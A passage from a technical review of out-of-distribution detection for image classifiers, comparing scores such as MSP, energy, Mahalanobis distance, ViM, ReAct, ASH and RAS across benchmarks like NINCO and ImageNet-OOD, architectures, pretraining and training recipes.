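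The ranking on NINCO, the hand-checked set, also differed from the average ranking on the older sets. With a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the best method changed from ViM on the older sets to the Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. NINCO's images are cleaner than those in the older sets, but they also come from different classes, so contamination may not be the only cause of these changes.

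Even within NINCO, the best score depends on the class. With the same transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, compared with 36.9% for energy. It did better than energy on pictures of French fries (3% against 39%) but worse on pictures of doors (60% against 26%), so a test set with more doors and fewer fries would have favoured energy.

### Plain black images

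A classifier may also receive unfamiliar inputs that aren't photographs. For example, a camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor can produce a plain black image. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 "unit tests" of 400 simple synthetic images each. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 on those images is above 10%.

The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with and without pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K.

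| FPR95 | Black | White | Grey | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no pre-training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.7% |
| ViM, no pre-training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.4% |
| Mahalanobis, no pre-training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| MSP, pre-trained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.2% |
| ViM, pre-trained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41.5% |
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49.6% |

With the pre-trained network, ViM beats MSP on photographs but accepts every plain black image as in-distribution, while MSP rejects them all. ViM probably fails here because single-colour images have short feature vectors, which also cause errors with the Mahalanobis distance. A short vector has a small residual, so ViM subtracts little from the image's energy score.

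ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. MSP also failed some tests. With the ConvNeXt without pre-training, it accepted 60.5% of the images in a test with horizontal patterns.

An average over test sets would hide such failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately, because a mistake on a black image may matter more in practice than a mistake on a photo of a fur seal.

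### New classes or new styles?

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on new classes while changing the style of the images as little as possible. They took images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the thousand-class version. They removed all classes that overlap with the known ones, including broader classes such as "frozen dessert", which covers the known class "ice cream". They also removed every living organism, because the biological categories in ImageNet's class hierarchy are inconsistent. After 26 hours of manual checks, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

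They tested nine scores on this set and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source. The table gives each score's average AUROC on each set, over the same 13 convolutional networks, so the choice of network can't explain the differences between the columns.

| AUROC | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
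| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. The best score on ImageNet-OOD uses the cosine between the features and each class's weights, and it beats MSP by only 0.9 points. ReAct, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance are at least 15 points worse than MSP. ReAct's low results on both sets are partly due to the choice of networks and settings, since it does much better with the ResNet-50 it was tuned for.

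ImageNet-OOD is harder for every method, so the smaller gaps on it may not be due to style. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into groups of images at similar distances from the nearest ImageNet image. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels on a different dataset. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging known classes in a new style than at flagging new classes.

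An experiment with untrained networks gave further evidence. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so detectors that use it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any test set. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred images as OOD and to score noisy images as more in-distribution than clean photographs. Some of their response to image quality therefore doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

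ImageNet-OOD also has a narrow range, because it contains no animals or plants, while NINCO takes more than half of its classes from a collection of living species. Being good at separating similar species would not raise a method's score on ImageNet-OOD.

Whether a detector should respond to style depends on its purpose. A detector meant to find new classes should accept a drawing of a dog. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a setting they call full-spectrum detection. They left the OOD sets unchanged and added three kinds of images of known classes to the ID test set: corrupted images, images in other styles and newly collected photographs. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points.

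The order also changed. The table compares MSP with SHE and GradNorm. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the last layer.

| Near-OOD AUROC, ImageNet-1K | Standard | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% |

The three methods rank in the opposite order in the full-spectrum setting, although they are within two points of each other. MOS, which trains the classifier with its classes sorted into groups, had the smallest drop of any method, with its AUROC falling from 72.85% to 66.17%.

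MSP's loss here, the largest of any score, is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that it is less sensitive to style than newer detectors, because they did not test SHE or GradNorm. When they compared new classes with known classes in other styles, MSP had an AUROC of 48.0% on ImageNet-R, against 35.9% for ViM and 35.0% for ReAct. Even MSP was slightly worse than chance in their comparison, so all nine scores tended to rate an unknown object in an ordinary photograph as more familiar than a known object in an unusual style.

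If the detector is meant to prevent mistakes, refusing some of these images makes sense, because the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54.35% on the full-spectrum mixture.

The failure-detection definition, which counts only correctly classified images as ID, changes which score is best, even with the same networks and images. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes, but MSP is better by 2.8 points at finding failures. Yang and colleagues traced this to images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. The maximum logit ranks these images higher than MSP does, while the two scores rank new classes about the same. The maximum logit is therefore better at finding new classes because it accepts ambiguous images of known classes, like the dog in the twelve-class example, but accepting them makes it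 worse at avoiding errors.

### Can a classifier's features answer the question at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scores or cleaner test sets can't solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Its features show whether an input resembles the training images in those respects, and its logits show how uncertain it is between the known labels. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

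In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 on only three classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy. But training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so when they tested it on dogs, the features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

NINCO contains a similar case on a larger scale. The Mahalanobis distance with a pre-trained vision transformer accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with the known class "sea lion". A transformer that classifies images into the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes recognised 92% of them as fur seals, so the photographs contain information that the detector for the thousand-class network missed.

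The argument also gives a reason why rankings change with the test data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD increases with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A detector built only from ID data can at best estimate the denominator. The numerator depends on which OOD inputs will arrive, so two test sets can require opposite rankings of the same inputs.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. The detector scores each input by its density under a normal distribution centred at μ. The correct model of the ID data has μ = 0, which ranks inputs by how close they are to 0 and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model with μ very far to the left fits the ID data badly, but it ranks inputs from left to right, which gives the best possible AUROC, 92.1%.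 If the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead, the correct model would still reach 85.5%, while the shifted one would fall to 7.9%.

The same effect appears in real features. With four networks trained on ImageNet, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature-space directions that worked best for a given OOD set raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so knowing which directions to keep requires OOD images.

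Logit-based scores have a different weakness. They can fail when an ID image is ambiguous or when the classifier confidently labels an OOD image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which makes the classifier uncertain even though the images are clearly ID. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

To show the opposite error, Li and colleagues use the "striped" category of Textures, on which all the scores did about as well as chance. This example is weaker than it looks because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues had pointed out, images in that category often show zebra stripes. Zebra is a known class, so a detector should accept those images.

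Combining features and logits did not reliably help. ViM and a sum of MSP and the Mahalanobis distance beat their components on some networks and test sets but not on others. Adding an "other" class, which requires retraining, worked only for OOD inputs that resembled that class's training examples. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "other" class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

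Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result for each network by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. Even with the largest network they tried, DINOv2's ViT-G/14, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the features, but that claim is too strong because a linear classifier is not the best possible one. Methods based on distances to class means or nearest neighbours can produce curved boundaries, which might separate features that a flat boundary cannot.

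The argument shows that good detection on one test set doesn't guarantee good detection on another, but not that post-hoc scores are useless. ASH's far-OOD AUROC of 95.74% on ImageNet-1K is far above chance, and Li and colleagues accept that these scores sometimes do reasonably well and that pre-training on many classes generally improves them. Their argument does rule out a score that is best for every kind of OOD input. Tajwar and colleagues drew a similar lesson in 2021, suggesting that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and that researchers should study more specific versions of it.

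In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) argues that some apparent failures come from badly built tests and are easy to fix. One detector, which measures how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of only 32.6% on a set of scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of ID data, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

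The same correction reversed the order of two standard scores. With the memos in the training data, KNN beat the Mahalanobis distance by 63.4% to 55.5%. Without them, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly ahead, 93.7% to 92.4%.

This reply complements Li and colleagues' argument more than it refutes it. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to the OOD labels separated the two groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets for the same mistake. The check flagged only one pair, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair rather than to a leak.

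## Does the best score stay best when the architecture changes?

Most comparisons between CIFAR and ImageNet change the network along with the images. Zhang and colleagues kept the ImageNet test sets fixed and changed only the classifier, comparing a ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on both transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better.

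They published this comparison as a chart. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list the ViT-B/16 results for each test set, which gives these averages:

| AUROC, near / far | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% / 95.7% | 53.2% / 51.6% |
| ReAct | 77.4% / 93.7% | 69.3% / 85.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% / 86.4% | 80.1% / 92.6% |
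| GEN | 76.9% / 89.8% | 76.3% / 91.3% |
| MSP | 76.0% / 85.2% | 73.5% / 86.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% / 89.5% | 62.4% / 79.0% |
| ViM | 72.1% / 92.7% | 77.0% / 92.8% |
| KNN | 71.1% / 90.2% | 74.1% / 90.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% / 74.3% | 79.0% / 92.6% |

On near-OOD images, ASH falls from first place to last, and the plain Mahalanobis distance rises from last to second. For the seventeen post-hoc methods with results on both networks, the rankings by average AUROC over the five OOD sets have a correlation of −0.39. With so few methods, a value like that could arise by chance, but it makes a strong positive relationship unlikely. The correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K rankings was weakly positive.

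ReAct's drop comes mostly from the energy score it uses. Energy loses more than 13 points on near-OOD images, and ReAct still beats it by about 7 points on the transformer. GEN uses the same logits as energy but barely changes. It ignores their overall level, so that level probably makes the energy score less reliable on this network.

Zhang and colleagues expected the transformers to be better at detection because they are more accurate classifiers, at 81.14% and 81.59% against 76.18% for the ResNet-50. They found no clear advantage, and suspect this is because most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks. The networks were also trained differently, so architecture may not explain the whole difference in their results.

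### Twenty-six networks on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet classifiers, both transformers and convolutional networks, on their hand-checked NINCO images. The best combination was the Mahalanobis distance with a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The same score had an average FPR95 of 27.5% with that network but 85.9% with a ResNet-50, worse than MSP's 72.4%.

The tests included two cosine scores. The first is the largest cosine between an image's features and the mean features of any class. The second, relative cosine, applies a softmax to these cosines, so it measures how much closer the image is to one class than to the others. The table summarises the FPR95 results for nine scores.

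| Score | Networks where it beats MSP | Networks where it is the best score | Largest loss to MSP, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 23 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Relative cosine | 23 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 | 6 | 5.5 |
| ViM | 17 | 2 | 26.0 |
| Maximum logit | 16 | 1 | 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 | 2 | 24.2 |
| ReAct with energy | 14 | 2 | 39.1 |
| Energy | 11 | 0 | 24.4 |
| KNN | 10 | 0 | 16.8 |

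Each of seven scores is the best choice for at least one network. Only the relative Mahalanobis distance and the two cosine scores beat MSP fairly consistently, and the margin is small when they lose. The plain Mahalanobis distance is the best choice for only two networks, both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

The cosine scores may be more reliable because they don't depend on the length of the feature vector. Müller and Hein found that the plain Mahalanobis distance fails on networks where this length varies a lot, and a cosine can't fail in that way. But KNN doesn't depend on length either, and it beats MSP on only 10 networks, so this can't be the whole explanation. KNN compares an image with individual training images, while the cosine scores compare it with class means.

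The plain distance does better against MSP when the metric is AUROC. It then beats MSP on 22 of the 26 networks instead of 15, and the relative distance beats MSP on all 26.

Performance on simple synthetic images also depends on the network. The Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image with a ConvNeXt but rejected them all with the pretrained ViT. ViM accepted every white image even with the ViT. The cosine scores were again more reliable. Each failed more than one of the 17 synthetic tests on only 7 of the 26 networks.

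Some photographs are difficult for both architectures. With the Mahalanobis distance, the ViT accepted as in-distribution 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. The ConvNeXt rarely did better on classes the ViT handled poorly, and it also missed some that the ViT detected, such as the long-tailed silverfish.

### The same architecture with different pretraining

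Several of the 26 networks are versions of ViT-B that take images 384 pixels wide, so comparing them shows what changes when the architecture stays nearly the same. DeiT3 is a training recipe for such transformers. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and the CLIP versions here were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-12K is a subset of ImageNet-21K.

| FPR95 on NINCO | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative cosine |
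|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-21K first | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-21K first, DeiT3 | 86.7% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| CLIP first | 86.2% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.8% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 39.1% |

The four pretrained networks differ in accuracy by only one point, but the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 is twice as high on three of them as on the fourth. The advice to use the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer therefore holds for only one kind of pretraining. For the last network in the table, MSP would be a better choice.

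Pretraining on more images doesn't always help either. An EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, reached 86.8% accuracy with pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, and 84.9% without it. But the relative Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 68.7% with the pretraining, compared with 54.6% without it. The lowest FPR95 from any score was also higher with the pretraining, at 55.7% (maximum logit) compared with 53.7% (relative cosine).

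Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining can help by raising accuracy, which improves MSP, and by producing features that suit the distance-based scores. The pretrained BiT shows the second effect most clearly. Its accuracy is only 82.3%, and its FPR95 is 67.8% with MSP but 40.7% with ViM. No network trained on ImageNet alone got below 53.7% with any score.

ImageNet-21K contains many of the supposedly unknown classes, so networks pretrained on it may have seen them before. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compared the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K with those that don't. The pretrained networks' advantage was not substantially larger on the overlapping classes.

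Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. They trained only a linear classifier on its features. DINOv2 beat an ordinary ViT-B in every OOD comparison with both MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP, used without any ImageNet training, was clearly better than the ordinary ViT-B on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. They tested only these two scores because most other detectors don't work with CLIP used this way.

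### Activation shaping across eight networks

Zhao and colleagues tested activation shaping on eight ImageNet networks and eight OOD sets. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the networks. MobileNetV2 is a small convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer uses fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention.

| AUROC | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MLP-Mixer-B | MLP-Mixer-L |
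|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.26% | 77.41% | 77.40% | 77.26% | 80.31% | 79.93% |
| Energy | 81.01% | 82.83% | 67.65% | 60.14% | 78.42% | 79.01% |
| ReAct | 86.54% | 85.37% | 76.86% | 80.10% | 77.18% | 78.32% |
| ASH-B | 88.62% | 88.28% | 46.68% | 49.85% | 21.73% | 83.15% |
| ASH-S | 90.25% | 88.24% | 18.52% | 19.27% | 33.91% | 19.29% |
| OptFS (energy) | 88.56% | 86.62% | 82.66% | 84.21% | 75.94% | 78.11% |

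ASH-S is the best method on the ResNet-50 and the worst in the table on both transformers. Its AUROC of 18.52% on the ViT is far below chance, so it usually ranks OOD images above familiar ones. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 81.48%, better than MSP, but nobody could know to reverse it without OOD images. ASH-B is even less predictable, since it is the best method in the table on the larger MLP-Mixer and the worst on the smaller one.

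Zhao and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which had tuned them mostly on convolutional networks. But poor settings can't fully explain the failure, because Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of only 22.68% for ASH-S on a ViT-B/16 even with its best settings, chosen using held-out OOD images.

### What negative features do to the scaling factor

Guglielmo and Masana trace the failure of SCALE and ASH-S to negative features. Both methods rely on the ratio of s₁, the sum of all the features, to s₂, the sum of the largest ones. Without a ReLU, negative features can cancel positive ones in s₁ and make it close to zero or negative.

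The toy network shows how this can reverse a correct ranking. The weights are the same as before, but the features can now be negative. s₂ is the sum of the top two features.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (3, 2.5, −2.5, −2) | (2, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Logits | (5.5, −4.5) | (3.5, −1) |
| Energy score | 5.50 | 3.51 |
| s₁, all features | 1 | 2.5 |
| s₂, top two | 5.5 | 3.5 |
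| SCALE factor | exp(0.18) = 1.20 | exp(0.71) = 2.04 |
| Leading logit after scaling | 6.60 | 7.15 |

Plain energy ranks the two inputs correctly. The familiar input has stronger positive and negative features, but they nearly cancel in s₁, so the input gets the smaller factor and ranks below the unfamiliar one. ASH-S produces the same leading logits. ASH-B divides s₁ equally between the top two features, which gives leading logits of 1 and 2.5, so it also reverses the order.

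Convolutional networks can have this problem too. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have features that are never negative. The other eight include ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, which are convolutional but replace the ReLU with smooth functions that produce some negative values.

### Pruning can do more damage than scaling

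The scaling factor can't be the only problem, because ASH-P fails too and doesn't use one. It only sets the smaller features to zero. Guglielmo and Masana's results, averaged over the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet, allow us to compare the two operations:

| AUROC | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.76% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 59.05% | 65.22% | 68.64% |
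| ASH-P (pruning only) | 63.24% | 16.89% | 22.32% |
| ASH-S (both) | 56.18% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
| ReAct (clipping) | 84.27% | 80.85% | 79.12% |

On the ViT, scaling alone worsens performance by less than 4 points, while pruning alone worsens it by 50. Scaling improves performance on the ConvNeXt. The EfficientNet is the only model on which scaling does more harm than pruning.

A likely reason is that "smallest" means something different when features can be negative. After a ReLU, the smallest features are close to zero and contribute little. In a ViT, they include the most negative features, which can be strong evidence for a class that gives them negative weights. Suppose class 1 in the toy network has weights of (1, 1, −1, −1). The familiar input in the last example then has a class 1 logit of 10, and an unfamiliar input with features (4, 2, −0.5, −0.5) has a logit of 7. Pruning the two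 smallest features from each input lowers the familiar input's logit to 5.5 and the unfamiliar input's to 6, so the unfamiliar input now has the higher logit.

ReAct only lowers the largest features, so it preserves this evidence, and it improves on energy on all three networks. VRA also clips large features, but it sets small ones to zero as well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its AUROC on a ViT-B/16 was only 35.66%.

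Negative features don't always lead to such severe failure. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ASH-S reached 91.06%, which is worse than energy's 97.22% but far above chance.

### Do unfamiliar images always produce peaks?

Even among ResNets, the pattern that ReAct was designed to correct depends on the network. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size, then averaged them across images at each rank. The top activations were stronger for OOD images than for familiar ones in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, as Sun and colleagues had found, but weaker in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200.

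The three ResNet-18 setups share this pattern although their training data differ, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that it depends more on the model than on the dataset. ReAct's results fit this suggestion. It raised average AUROC by 3.1 points on the ResNet-50 but changed it by less than one point on the ResNet-18. Some of the ranking changes between CIFAR and ImageNet may therefore come from switching networks. Training both networks on the same classes would be a cleaner test.

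The same measurements cast doubt on the explanation for why SCALE works. Its theory requires the ratio of mean activation to standard deviation to be higher for familiar images than for OOD ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition failed in three of the four main OpenOOD setups. Yet SCALE improved on energy in all of them except CIFAR-10, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition failed.

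### Methods designed to work on any network

OptFS, which learns a multiplier for each range of feature values, was an early attempt to make shaping work across architectures. Its maximum-logit version had the best average AUROC over Zhao and colleagues' eight networks, at 83.23%, compared with 81.32% for ReAct and 78.48% for MSP. But both versions of OptFS did worse than MSP on the two MLP-Mixers.

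Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), two of whom also worked on ASH, proposed a different remedy in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, LTS, leaves the features unchanged and multiplies the logits by (s₁/s₂)². For the original toy inputs, this gives leading logits of 11.6 for A and 8.9 for B, which is the right order. They tested LTS on Zhao and colleagues' eight ImageNet architectures and on a DenseNet for CIFAR. They report a lower FPR95 than OptFS across architectures, with about the same AUROC.

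The LTS formula doesn't solve the problem of negative features. Squaring keeps the factor from being negative, but in the negative-feature example the factors are 0.03 for the familiar input and 0.51 for the unfamiliar one, so the leading logits become 0.18 and 1.79, an even worse reversal than SCALE's. If LTS works well on transformers, either features in real networks rarely cancel in this way, or something other than the formula prevents the error.

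Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), uses a fixed reference profile instead of the ratio. To build the profile, it sorts the features of each training image and averages the values at each rank across images. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. It then computes the energy score from the new features. RAS has no settings to tune, and it works whether or not the features are negative.

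After this step, every image has the same set of feature values, and only their positions differ. This removes B's peak in the original toy network, but it also removes most of the other differences. If the reference profile is (2.8, 2.6, 1.5, 1.1), A and B both get logits of (5.4, 2.6) because their two largest features are in the same positions, so RAS gives them the same score. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, so the positions contain much more information.

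| Average AUROC, ImageNet | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

RAS outperforms energy on all five networks and never falls below 81%. It has almost no effect on classification accuracy, which falls from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50 and stays at 81.14% on the ViT. The paper's claim that RAS beats every other shaping method in all settings except ImageNet with a ResNet-50 holds for FPR95 but not for AUROC. By AUROC, ReAct is slightly ahead of RAS on the EfficientNet, and SCALE and ASH-S are ahead on ImageNet-200.

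To find out why RAS works, Guglielmo and Masana tested its two halves separately. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, lowering only the features above the profile raised average AUROC by 2.01 points, raising only those below it added 2.17, and doing both added 2.86. RAS mainly made scores vary less within each group of images, rather than moving the group averages further apart. Its benefit therefore doesn't depend on whether OOD images have unusually strong or unusually weak activations.

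RAS can also preprocess features for the Mahalanobis distance. With a SwinV2-S, this lowered the average FPR95 from 52.4% to 37.6%. Only normalising the length of the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, lowered it to 38.9%. RAS also gives every feature vector the same length, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Scaling methods can work on these networks. AdaSCALE, the version of SCALE that chooses a percentile for each image, had an AUROC of 82.43% on the ViT and up to 85.97% on the ConvNeXt-B. Both were slightly higher than the AUROCs for RAS, although RAS had a lower FPR95.

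These comparisons are mostly between shaping methods. On the ViT-B/16, three methods that do not change the features do better than any of the shaping methods. Their average AUROCs are 87.60% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, 86.51% for ViM and 85.33% for GEN. RAS averages 81.48%, less than half a point above MSP.

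## Does the best score stay best when only the training recipe changes?

The ResNet-50 and the transformers in the last section differed in training as well as architecture. To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes.

One of the networks is the original ResNet-50, on which researchers developed many of the detectors. Fifteen come from a series trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. The rest mostly use other augmentations, contrastive or self-supervised learning, or modern recipes that combine many techniques. None was optimised for OOD detection.

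The eight OOD sets fall into four categories. The near and far categories contain the five sets usually used with ImageNet. The "extreme" sets are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of digits and clothes. The "synthetic" set contains the simple images that Bitterwolf and colleagues made for their unit tests. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors on held-out ID and OOD images because the default settings suit the standard recipe.

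The table gives AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. The timm recipes come from a popular library of image models, and torchvision is another.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Original | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
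| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| torchvision, second recipe | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Detection improves as accuracy rises to about that of the original network, then gets worse as accuracy rises further. Of the 26 networks more accurate than the original, only two, those trained with AugMix and AutoAugment, also have a higher average AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues report a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.38 for networks less accurate than the original and −0.082 for those at least as accurate. They calculated these values from the separate results of every detector and OOD category, which vary for many reasons besides accuracy. Averaging each network's results first gives stronger correlations of 0.74 and −0.58.

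Even so, networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different AUROCs. The networks trained with AugMix and timm A3 are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy but more than 10 points apart in AUROC.

### How much depends on the pairing of recipe and detector?

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results into shares due to each factor and to interactions, the effects of combinations of factors. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 90% with recipe A and 70% with recipe B, while another has 70% with A and 90% with B. Both detectors average 80%, as do both recipes, so the interaction between detector and recipe accounts for all the variation.

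| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Model and method together | 21.05% |
| Model | 9.69% |
| Model, method and OOD category together | 8.66% |
| Method | 7.08% |
| Method and OOD category together | 5.30% |
| Model and OOD category together | 3.39% |
| Residual | 10.62% |

The interaction between model and method has a larger share than their separate effects combined (16.77%). Choosing a detector that suits the network matters more than choosing the one that is best on average.

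These shares depend on the choice of test sets. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors perform poorly, the interaction's share of the variation rises to about a third and that of OOD category falls to about 7%. Without the far-OOD sets, the interaction's share falls to 16.51%. Each recipe also has only one trained network, so any effect of the random seed counts as an effect of the recipe.

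SCALE has the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. A rank of 1 is best, and random ordering would give an average of 11. GRAM is close behind at 6.54, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.08 to 6.22 for SCALE, 5.84 to 7.24 for GRAM). The paper calls GRAM second but elsewhere lists NNGuide, ASH and fDBD directly after SCALE.

### Specialists and steadier methods

SCALE, ASH and ReAct, and the weaker DICE and GradNorm, each perform at or near their own best on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues therefore describe methods such as SCALE and ReAct as specialists, tuned to the activation patterns that the standard recipe produces. Their iNaturalist results show that ReAct can quickly lose its advantage when the recipe changes.

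| FPR95 on iNaturalist | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| torchvision, second recipe | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct beats the maximum logit with the first three recipes but loses by 11 points with the fourth. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on changes progressively from the first recipe to the last. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the original network's feature vectors were on average 2.9 times as long as those from the second torchvision recipe. Near-zero activations were about a hundred times as common with that recipe as in the original network.

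GRAM and fDBD are steadier: averaged over the recipes, their AUROCs are only 1.74 and 2.17 points below their results on the original network. Neither score depends much on the absolute size of the activations. For example, in a network without bias terms, halving every feature halves both distances that fDBD compares, so their ratio stays the same.

A scoring function can perform consistently without being a good detector. KL matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, shows no decline in detection performance when the classifier's accuracy is high, but it is one of the lower-ranked methods.

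### Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong

A classifier's mistakes affect some scores much more than others. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each score separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and then from misclassified ID images. They also measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect classifications.

| AUROC | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
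|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

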